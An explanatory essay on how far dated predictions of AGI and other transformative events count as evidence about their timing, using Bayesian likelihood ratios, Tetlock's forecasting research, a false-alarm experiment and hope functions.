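# Whether dated predictions of imminent transformative events are evidence about timing

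## What a dated prediction claims and what makes a statement evidence

A dated prediction is a statement that an event will happen by or around a stated time. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, made one in April 2024, when he told the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). On August 31, 2026, after that date had passed, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, printed the two statements one after the other and accused him of quietly pushing back the date.

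Replacing a missed date with a later one for the same event is a deferral. It is arguable whether this was a clean deferral, since "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital" are different tests. The mathematician I. J. Good moved his own dates for machine intelligence in the last century, and religious groups have long done the same with the end of the world. The events at issue here are transformative. Transformative AI, for instance, means AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. How much a listener learns from such a date about when the event will come depends on what the speaker was claiming, which is often unclear, and on how much more likely the speaker was to give that date if the event was near than if it was not.

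### Five meanings of one sentence

Five speakers could mean five different things by the sentence "Human-level AI will be here by the end of 2027", even if they all use "human-level AI" to mean AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker means | If 2027 ends without human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Point date | It will have arrived by then | The statement was false |
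| Median date | It is as likely as not to have arrived by then | No refutation; half of all well-judged medians end this way |
| Full probability distribution | Each year has its own probability, and a good share falls by the end of 2027 | The forecaster loses credit according to how large that share was |
| Warning | It may arrive by then, and people should prepare | No refutation |
| Target | We are working to have built it by then | The builders are late, whatever odds they gave themselves |

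Musk came close to giving a pure point date in September 2026, when he said, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028. His 2024 remark was less definite because he said "probably", which suggests a chance above one half. A missed prediction at the end of 2025 counts much less against a forecaster who meant 55% than against one who meant 95%.

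Forecasters rarely give that number. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that most gave no degree of confidence or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different people use for very different probabilities. Without numbers, nobody can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence each time, but overconfident if they claimed 90%.

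A full probability distribution is the most informative kind of prediction, and it loses the most information when people summarize it. For example, a forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% during 2027, 15% during 2028 and 10% during 2029, with the remaining 45% for later or never. Her most probable single year is 2027, but her median is in 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. A headline that she "predicts 2027" would be defensible but would leave out almost all of this information.

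Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though the whole team still saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. When Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later estimates appeared, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project objects to this comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and gives medians for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here roughly AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all mental work). Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from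 2031 to January 2035. The project is right that a most likely year shouldn't be compared with a median, but both medians still moved later by two years or more. The team also concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and readers could easily take the year in the title as the forecast.

The same post restates the team's position as a warning that AGI might come soon and people should be ready for it. No number of years without AGI can refute that warning, whereas "10% a year" starts to look too high after enough of them. This is a strength if the warning was honest, but it could also be a convenient way to avoid being proved wrong. Retreating to the weaker claim can still be the right correction. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Steve Omohundro's argument that general AI systems will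 have certain potentially dangerous behaviours, and judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

Reporters can turn a hedged prediction into a point date. Gizmodo's headline *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) gives the date without qualification, but in the article Musk predicts that his company xAI could reach AGI within a couple of years, and maybe as soon as 2026. Because he runs the company, the date may also have been a target. The closest category in Armstrong and colleagues' classification is a plan, a conditional claim that whoever carries out certain steps will reach a certain goal. A manager may set a target she expects to miss because it makes people hurry, so reading the target as her median estimate attributes to her a belief she never stated.

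### The likelihood ratio

Once a listener knows what the speaker claimed, she can ask how much it should change her beliefs. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) sets out an approach that starts with a prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before the new evidence. She then asks how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with these two likelihoods to give a posterior, the probability she should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the first likelihood divided by the second, and Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* uses it to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The evidence supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and has no bearing on it if the ratio is exactly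 1.

A listener starts with a 20% prior that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. A forecaster then predicts that it will. The listener thinks this forecaster would make that prediction with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false.

- Likelihood ratio: 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5
- Prior odds: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- Posterior odds: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375
- Posterior probability: 0.375 ÷ 1.375 ≈ 27%

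Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, AI arrives in time in 200, and the forecaster announces that it will in 180 of those. It doesn't arrive in time in the other 800, but she still announces that it will in 480 of them. A listener who has heard the announcement is therefore in one of 660 situations, and AI arrives in time in 180 of those.

A different forecaster might say "within ten years" with probability 0.9 whether or not the event will happen in that time. The listener would hear this in 180 of the 200 situations where the event happens within ten years and in 720 of the 800 where it doesn't. The event happens in 180 of those 900 situations, or 20%, which is the probability the listener started with. His prediction is therefore no evidence about whether the event will happen within ten years, even if he is sincere and turns out to be right.

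The first forecaster's silence would have been more informative than her prediction, because people who predict the event most of the time convey little by predicting it again. She keeps quiet in 20 of the 200 situations and in 320 of the 800, so a listener who noticed that she had not named a near date should lower their probability from 20% to about 6%.

The prior matters as much as the ratio. The same statement raises a listener's probability from 2% to only about 3%, but from 50% to 60%. To move a listener from 20% to 50%, the ratio would have to be 4, meaning the forecaster is four times as likely to say "within ten years" when it is true as when it is false. The 0.9 and 0.6 are invented. For a real forecaster, the listener has to estimate these figures from what she knows, how she has done before and what she gains by speaking.

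Philosophers disagree about whether the likelihood ratio is the best measure of how strong evidence is. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, discusses three alternatives: the difference between posterior and prior, the posterior divided by the prior, and the difference between the two likelihoods. In the example, these are about 7 percentage points, 1.36 and 0.3. The choice of measure affects how one ranks evidence by strength, but under all four measures a statement is worthless as evidence if the forecaster would have made it either way.

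### The statement, its reasons and its effects

So far the evidence has been only that someone made a prediction. In 2024 Musk also gave a reason for his. He said the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year. Anyone can check that figure without relying on Musk, and if it is correct, it may bear on timing however poor his date was. The missed date does not show that the figure was wrong. Musk may only have been too quick to conclude that more hardware would lead to a mind better than any human's.

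Marcus alleges that Musk's projections miss in whichever direction raises his share price, though the missed dates Marcus cites would look the same if Musk were merely an optimist. If Marcus is right, Musk would have named a near date whether or not the event was near, so the likelihood ratio of his statement falls towards 1. Musk's motive does not change how fast hardware has grown. Keeping the statement separate from the reasons for it also helps avoid double counting. Someone who has already raised her estimate because of hardware growth should not raise it again because a forecaster who relies on the same growth has named a year.

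A prediction can have large effects without being accurate. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Spending on that scale is good evidence that people took the expectation seriously, but not that they were right. The spending may also bring AGI closer, in which case the predictions themselves helped change the date. A 10% probability can be enough to justify preparation, so a warning that rightly moved people to act may still give an unlikely date.

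### Deciding whether the event has arrived

The worked example assumed that after ten years everyone could say whether human-level AI had arrived. Events in September 2026 tested that assumption. On September 3 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that in the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had dismissed AGI days earlier as a very poorly defined term. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to AGI. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said flatly that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman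 named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Test results could not settle the matter. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can nearly always solve, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten tasks, with success at eight to count as strong evidence of generality. On the eve of the release, Marcus wrote that AI had solved approximately zero of them.

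The choice of definition can shift the date by decades. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came when machines acquired language, and he had argued in 2023 that it was already here. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 Huang said AGI had been achieved because an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, though he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gives a much later median date of 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). It defines AGI as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost.

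Definitions also become stricter or looser over time. AI researchers used to tighten theirs whenever a program met it, as they did after chess and again after Go. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that recent announcements succeed only by weakening what the term has historically meant. A forecaster with a loose definition can say her prediction came true, and a critic with a stricter one can say it didn't, without either getting a fact wrong.

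Even with a fixed definition, a prediction would be hard to judge if the event arrived gradually. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Machines could meet that standard one occupation at a time over many years, with no single day on which the prediction came true. Muehlhauser gives the older example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 does not have this problem. Muehlhauser accepts that a vague forecast can still be judged when every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict.

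Even a forecast for the coming year can be hard to grade. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of the field publishes such forecasts and grades them a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded so far, of which 33 were hits, 23 misses and 13 "partials". The success rate is 48% if a partial counts for nothing and 57% if it counts for half. One partial went to a forecast that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery; several groups reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement that they were meaningful. Among the nine new forecasts, one says that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, which anyone can check in a year. Another says only "AGI 2027." It was true before the report was published on Agüera y Arcas's definition, and is probably false on LEAP's. Unless the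 editors publish a definition first, they will have to choose one already knowing whether it makes the forecast a hit or a miss.

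## How far to trust a forecaster, before and after a date is missed

Nobody can score a forecast such as "AGI 2027" yet. Until someone can, a listener who is unable to assess AI research herself has only the forecaster's word, and she has to treat it as testimony, much as a juror would. Even an honest, well-informed forecaster may give her no new evidence about timing. He might have named a near date whatever the facts were, he may have taken the date from another forecaster, or she may already know his reasons. She may also be hearing him only because reporters and investors like bold forecasters. If the date passes without the event, she has to decide how much the miss should lower her trust in him.

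### Habit, incentives and reasons already known

The forecaster in the earlier worked example says "within ten years" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.6 if it is false, so hearing him raises a listener's estimate from 20% to 27%. The 0.6 reflects whatever would lead him to name a near date even if the event were far off, such as an optimistic temperament, loyalty to his field or a company that needs investors. If those pressures raise it to 0.8, his prediction raises her estimate only to 22%. If he dislikes near dates and the figure is just 0.3, her estimate rises to 43%. An early date from a long-standing sceptic is therefore much stronger evidence than one from an enthusiast, even if the two know equally much.

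Incentives can distort a forecast without any dishonesty. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and well-informed generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, up to 25 years ahead (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). They expected specialists to overstate the dangers in their own field, because an expert on nuclear proliferation matters more if nuclear weapons are about to spread, but still to keep part of their advantage. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear proliferation, though not on borders. The study was small and gave its participants little time to think, and Tetlock and colleagues call it surprising that they found anything worth writing up. The result gives some reason to discount a specialist who has an interest in the answer,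 but not to ignore him.

Whether a prediction is informative also depends on what the listener already knows and how well she can interpret it. A forecaster who relies only on facts she has already counted may still be better at judging what they imply, and she can then learn from his date how a trained person weighs them. She can learn much more if he has seen something she hasn't, such as test results for a model his employer hasn't released, but she can't check what he saw.

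### Copied and selected predictions

Suppose a second forecaster, as good as the first, also says "within ten years". If he reached that view independently, the listener multiplies her odds by 1.5 again, from 0.375 to 0.5625, and her estimate rises from 27% to 36%. "Independently" means that the first forecast would not help someone who already knew whether the event was coming to guess the second. If the second forecaster merely repeats the first, he would say the same thing whether or not the event was coming, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 27%. Ten independent forecasters, including the first, would raise her estimate to about 94%, but it would stay at 27% if the other nine were only repeating the first.

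Most real cases lie in between. If the second forecaster repeats the first forecaster half the time and otherwise judges for himself, he will agree with probability 0.95 if the prediction is true and 0.8 if it is false. That ratio of about 1.19 raises the listener's probability from 27% to only 31%. His disagreement, however, is as strong as evidence from a fully independent forecaster who disagrees. He disagrees with probability 0.05 if the prediction is true and 0.2 if it is false, which is the same one-to-four ratio as for the independent forecaster (0.1 to 0.4), and this lowers the listener's probability from 27% to about 9%. Among people who read the same reports and go to the same conferences, one more person agreeing is therefore weak evidence, but a dissenter deserves close attention.

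The same point affects how to combine probability forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 20% and end at 27%. If they relied on the same evidence, the combined forecast should also be 27%. If each had separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it should be 36%. As Tetlock and colleagues explain, simple averaging works well when forecasters share their information and differ only through random error. When each holds different information, it is better to account for how far each has moved from the base rate, because the average understates the combined effect of their evidence.

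A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that if one person keeps making the same prediction, perhaps nothing is coming, but if the number of people making it grows from one to two to ten, the event may be getting close. This works only if the ten people examined the evidence independently, since predictions can also spread by fashion. Long-range forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have been open to this doubt from the beginning, because very few independent groups made the early ones.

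Even independent forecasters can mislead the public if someone else chooses which of them it hears. A newspaper that wants a story about early AGI can keep calling forecasters until one names a near date. Suppose it has 20 to call, and each would name a near date with probability 0.3 if the event is near and 0.1 if it is not. A reader who picked one at random and heard a near date could apply a likelihood ratio of 3, raising her probability that the event is near from 20% to 43%. But the newspaper will find at least one such forecaster 99.9% of the time if the event is near and 88% of the time if it is not, so its story has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 and should raise her probability only to 22%. She would learn much more from a survey that reported how many of the 20 named a near date, which should be around six if the event is near and two if it is not.

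The best-known evidence on which experts get heard comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For almost 20 years he collected predictions from experts on politics and economics. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. On average the experts barely beat giving each outcome a one-third chance. They did much better than a group of undergraduates but worse than simply assuming that recent trends would continue.

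Tetlock divided the experts by thinking style into "hedgehogs," who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes," who combine many smaller ideas and doubt them all a little. Foxes were more accurate. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs made bolder predictions and were wrong more often than right when they were boldest. More overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media, which preferred decisive hedgehogs to equivocal foxes. Some hedgehogs answered that their goal was to influence people and get quoted, not to be accurate. But the wish to make an impact was unrelated to thinking style or accuracy. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from which experts the media choose, and less from experts who shade their views to please an audience, though correlational evidence cannot settle this.

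The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, concludes that the charismatic expert with a great story is probably wrong. That is sensible advice about a single guest on a news programme, but it goes too far as advice to ignore bold thinkers altogether. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors cancelled out. Someone who reads only the most quotable hedgehog doesn't get the benefit of averaging.

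### Correcting for a known bias

An inaccurate forecaster can still be informative if his errors are regular. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that when the experts he studied were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A listener who knows this can read "90%" as "70%" and use the forecast. This works only if the errors are stable and the forecaster's predictions change when the facts do.

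A forecaster's dates can be wrong and still be evidence about timing. Suppose an event will come in 2030 and a forecaster always predicts half the true wait. In 2020 he predicts 2025, in 2024 he predicts 2027, and in 2028 he predicts 2029. All three dates are wrong, but anyone who knows his habit can double the predicted wait each time and get 2030. Another forecaster always says the event is two years away, so in the same three years he predicts 2022, 2026 and 2030. His last date is right, but it is no evidence about timing, because he would have given it even if the event had been due in 2050. To tell the two apart, it helps to check whether the predicted wait shrinks. The first forecaster's falls from five years to three to one, while the second's stays at two.

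The habit is hard to learn in time, because nobody knows the outcome of a one-off event beforehand. The listener has to infer it from the forecaster's record on other questions. This approach has some support, since LeCompte reports that the individuals who did best on short-term questions also did best on long-term ones and on questions outside their own field. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has proposed a correction of this general kind for the dates that leaders of AI companies give. Any such correction fails if the habit changes. A forecaster who hears that people are doubling his figures may start doubling them himself, and listeners who still double them will then expect twice the true wait.

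### Warnings that have not come true yet

People usually trust a forecaster less after a predicted date passes without the event. Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they often lower their trust far too much. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and later against 500 mg, and both are harmless. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

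When a step passes without the predicted event, trust in the forecaster should fall by an amount that depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Alexander works this out for the fear that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Someone finds two theories equally believable, one that each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk of a nuclear strike and one that it carries no risk. She then sees three new types delivered without a strike. The probability of that outcome is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.94, under the first theory and 1 under the second, so her confidence in the 2% theory should fall only from 50% to about 48.5%.

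His opposite case is a pundit called Penny Panic, who says at every election that there is a 90% chance one party will abolish democracy if it wins. A listener who had thought the chance close to zero decides that Penny's view and their own are equally likely to be right, and so estimates 45%. The party wins three times and elections go on as before. If Penny were right, the probability of that would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The listener's confidence in her should drop from 50% to about 0.1%, and their estimate for the next term from 45% to 0.09%.

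The same calculation works for other stated probabilities. In each row, the listener starts at 50%, and the rival view is that the event will not happen at all.

| Chance the forecaster gives at each step | Confidence in him after 1 quiet step | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

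A forecaster who warns of a small risk at each step loses trust slowly as the event fails to occur. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for how a constant risk adds up. If the chance at each step is *f* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% annual risk comes to 63.4% over a century, and people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks mount. A 2% risk per step comes to 51% after 35 steps. If the event has not occurred in any of them, confidence in the 2% theory should have fallen from 50% to about 33%.

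When a forecaster loses all credibility, the listener should return to the estimate she held before she heard him, not a lower one. Alexander illustrates this with the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. If a pundit says that Castro will die this year and he survives, the sensible estimate for next year is still the one in the actuarial table. Alexander says he once wrongly treated the worry about an ageing president's mental decline as settled because earlier claims had come to nothing. He puts an old man's chance of developing dementia at about 4% a year, and the political motives of some of the people raising the worry did not reduce that risk.

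Alexander's broader claim is that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. This is correct as far as it goes, because a forecast that gave a 98% chance of nothing happening at a given step is not contradicted when nothing happens. He limits the claim to events that must happen at some point and grow more likely with each step, such as death at some age or poisoning at some dose. Penny's case doesn't qualify, he argues, since nothing makes the end of democracy more likely at each election. He includes AI because he would find it surprising if AI had still not become dangerous by 2500.

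Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten reply that people often disagree about whether the event is inevitable at all. One of them uses a guessing game to show how a small doubt about this grows. A player has to find a number between 1 and 100, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it lies outside that range. She guesses upward to 99 and is told that the number is higher. The answer is now probably 100, but the chance that it lies outside the range has risen to about 9%, because nearly all the other possibilities have been ruled out. Alexander accepts the principle. He says that if Castro were still alive at 150, one would have to take seriously the hypothesis that Castro was immortal, but that one would hardly need to at 110, since a few ordinary people live that long.

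Actuarial tables show the age at which a person's survival becomes surprising. Another commenter asked what would play that role for an experimental drug or for AI. The reply was that one can still spread a prior over possible thresholds, but that this is harder for AI because it is unclear whether to measure progress towards the threshold in years, computing power or training data. So a listener can agree with Alexander's logic and still not know how many steps must pass without harm before someone who is sure that dangerous AI must come should start to doubt it.

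Warnings that are so hard to refute are also uninformative about timing. If a doctor would warn at every dose, whatever the drug, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of which dose is deadly. Alexander describes warnings of caution as reminders of a risk that is small at any given moment but adds up over time. Such a reminder can be well worth heeding, but the tenth one gives no evidence about whether the danger is closer than it was at the first.

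A harsher objection is that a warner who never gives a probability can never be wrong. One commenter compares claims about the danger of AGI to the biblical verse that says no man knows the day or the hour. But the advice that comes with a warning sometimes implies a probability. If a forecaster tells a town to spend $1,000 on road salt to avoid a $5,000 loss, his advice makes financial sense only if he thinks ice is at least 20% likely. Over a winter, the town can check whether ice forms on at least a fifth of the nights he warns about. This check doesn't work for disasters so large that even a tiny chance justifies acting. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of prevention, the advice implies only that the chance is at least 0.1%, and no one will live through enough cases to test that. The objection therefore stands for events on the scale of transformative AI, unless the warner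 states a probability.

### An experiment on false alarms

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used the same costs to study how false alarms affect the people who receive them. The analysis covered 354 University of Washington students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. Most also received advice from a computerized decision aid. Every group had 18 freezing nights, but the experimenters varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salt. A low threshold produced many false alarms, and a high one left some freezing nights without a warning.

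| Aid recommends salt from a freezing chance of | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Final balance if a player always obeyed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $0 | 2.76 |

In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment on weather decisions, players trusted a decision aid more when it gave fewer false alarms. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as saying this was the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of from a controlled experiment on weather decisions, and notes that the effect was moderate. Players made worse decisions when the aid's false alarm rate was very high or very low. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% eliminated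 eleven false alarms but did not significantly change how well players decided or how often they followed the advice.

Showing some groups the probability of freezing next to the recommendation helped more. Among players whose aid used the 20% threshold, this cut the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991, and they followed the advice more often. Their trust also rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though a difference of that size could have been due to chance.

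The best advice in the experiment was wrong on 29 of the 45 nights when it called for salt. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a warner is doing a bad job, if a missed event would do much more harm than an unneeded precaution. The players' trust was a poor guide to which advice to follow. They trusted the aid with the 40% threshold at least as much as any other, although it missed 11 of 18 freezes and a player who always followed it would have ended with nothing. The experiment is a limited model of long-range forecasting, because the players were students with small prizes at stake and got 60 rounds of quick feedback, while someone who follows predictions of AGI may see only a few dates pass in her lifetime. Even in the best group, more than half of the warnings were false alarms, so the experiment shows little about how people treat a warner who is usually right.

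### Right about the event, wrong about the date

A forecaster who missed his date often says that he was right about the event and wrong only about the timing. Tetlock found that experts used this and six other defences to protect their views. According to LeCompte, the others included an unforeseeable shock, a near miss and having made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of caution. Any of these may be true in a given case. To test whether experts relied on them too much, Tetlock compared how far they changed their minds after a wrong forecast with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem. Foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%, and some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% and foxes 60%. A hedgehog who was right and wrong about equally often could therefore become more confident in his theory over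 the years.

Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in a fast model, under which an event has a 90% chance of happening by his date, and 30% confident in a slow model, under which it has a 20% chance. He announces an overall chance of 69%. The date passes without the event. That outcome had a 10% chance under the fast model and an 80% chance under the slow one, so his confidence in the fast model should drop from 70% to about 23%. If he updated only as much as Tetlock's average fox, he would stop at 42%. The average hedgehog would still be at 61% and would probably announce a new date not much later than the old one.

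Many of Tetlock's experts said that their own forecasts had been near misses, but Collins reports that almost none of them offered the same excuse to rivals whose predictions had failed. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more of them, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap with the foxes. Some hedgehogs also argued that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. But they believed in trends that contradicted one another, so most of these hedgehogs had to be wrong whatever happened. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the things that then happened, so without a written record, a forecaster may sincerely believe that he was never far off.

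A listener who gives forecasters credit for near misses has to decide which ones count, and that choice can determine who looks reliable. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their long-range forecasts as if certain events had happened before 2022. Treating Iran as having acquired a nuclear weapon increased the specialists' lead over the generalists, while treating a nuclear war as having occurred eliminated it.

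The timing defence is sometimes sound, because some events come late for reasons that leave the forecaster's main idea intact. It is fairest when he named the possible causes of delay beforehand. Suppose the forecaster with the two models had said that a trade war would cut off supplies and lower the fast model's figure from 90% to 20%, and a trade war then broke out. Under both models, the event now had a 20% chance of arriving on time, so the miss favours neither and he may keep his 70%. If he thinks of the trade war only afterwards, the listener can't tell whether it was part of his model or whether he would have found an excuse for any miss. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that rival schools agree in advance on how far each result should shift their beliefs, and that those who honour the agreement be rewarded on public scorecards.

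The defence is also stronger if intermediate steps arrived. Suppose a working prototype by now had an 80% chance under the fast model and a 30% chance under the slow one, and the prototype exists. Treated as a separate piece of evidence, that raises confidence in the fast model from 23% back up to about 44%. The step has to be less likely under the slow model, since a milestone that was expected either way doesn't favour the fast one. Missing steps weaken a prediction, sometimes before its date arrives. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that death from cancer usually gives months of notice. A prediction that Castro would die of cancer within a month would deserve attention if doctors had found a tumour, and very little if a trustworthy examination had found none.

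Finally, a forecaster who misses a date should lower his confidence as well as move the date. Even with the prototype, the forecaster in the example has gone from 70% to 44% confidence in his fast model. If he names a new date and sounds as sure as he did the first time, he has ignored the miss, unless he can point to new evidence that makes up for it. Musk's prediction of September 2026 was broader and less hedged than the one he made in 2024. Progress in AI since 2024 may justify some of that extra confidence, but he gave no sign of having lowered his confidence because of the date he missed.

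## What continued non-arrival says about the date

A year without the event is itself evidence, even for someone who has never heard a forecast. Its implications depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is known and constant, the expected remaining wait stays the same. If the event can only happen within a certain period, a year without it makes it more likely to happen the next year but less likely to happen at all. If the rate is unknown, a year without the event should lengthen the expected remaining wait.

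### A known constant rate

If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of no arrival in *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the median wait is the *t* at which this equals one half. A median wait of twenty years requires an *h* of 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or about 3.4%. After ten years without arrival, the chance for the eleventh year is still 3.4%, and the median wait is still twenty years. Someone could therefore have said "twenty years away" every year from 1955 onwards and been consistent throughout, so the familiar joke about technologies that are always twenty years away does not by itself show that the forecasters were mistaken.

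However, a long run of years without the event is evidence against a fast rate. If the median wait is twenty years, the chance of seventy empty years is 0.5^3.5, or about 9%. If it is a hundred years, the chance is about 62%. Someone who started out equally confident in these two rates should now give the faster one a probability of only about 13%, and her median estimate of the remaining wait should have grown from about 41 years to about 83. She can keep her estimate at twenty years only if she was certain of that rate from the beginning or has evidence other than the waiting.

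Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar calculation for AI in 2012, in a passage reproduced with the online text of Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. They counted 56 years without AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field. If AI had had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of going 56 years without it would have been only 0.3%. At 1% a year, this would have been unsurprising, and at one in a million, almost certain. The 56 years are therefore strong evidence against a high constant rate, but they barely help to decide between an expected wait of 200 years and one of 2 million.

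### A window that may close

Some events can only arrive within a limited period, if they arrive at all. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening within twenty years, spread evenly at 4% a year, and leaves 20% for later or never. This is like looking for a letter that is equally likely to be in any of 25 drawers, five of them locked, and opening one unlocked drawer each year. After ten empty drawers, fifteen remain, ten of which can be opened. The chance of ever finding the letter has fallen from 80% to 10/15, or 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 4% to 1/15, or 6.7%.

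If the initial chance of arrival within a window of *n* years is *L*, then after *i* years without arrival that chance becomes *L*(*n* − *i*) ÷ (*n* − *Li*), and the chance of arrival in the next year is *L* ÷ (*n* − *Li*). Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions.

| Empty years so far | Chance of arrival within the window | Chance for the next year | Median date, in years from the start |
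|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 75% | 5% | 15 |
| 10 | 67% | 6.7% | 17.5 |
| 15 | 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 19 | 17% | 17% | None within the window |

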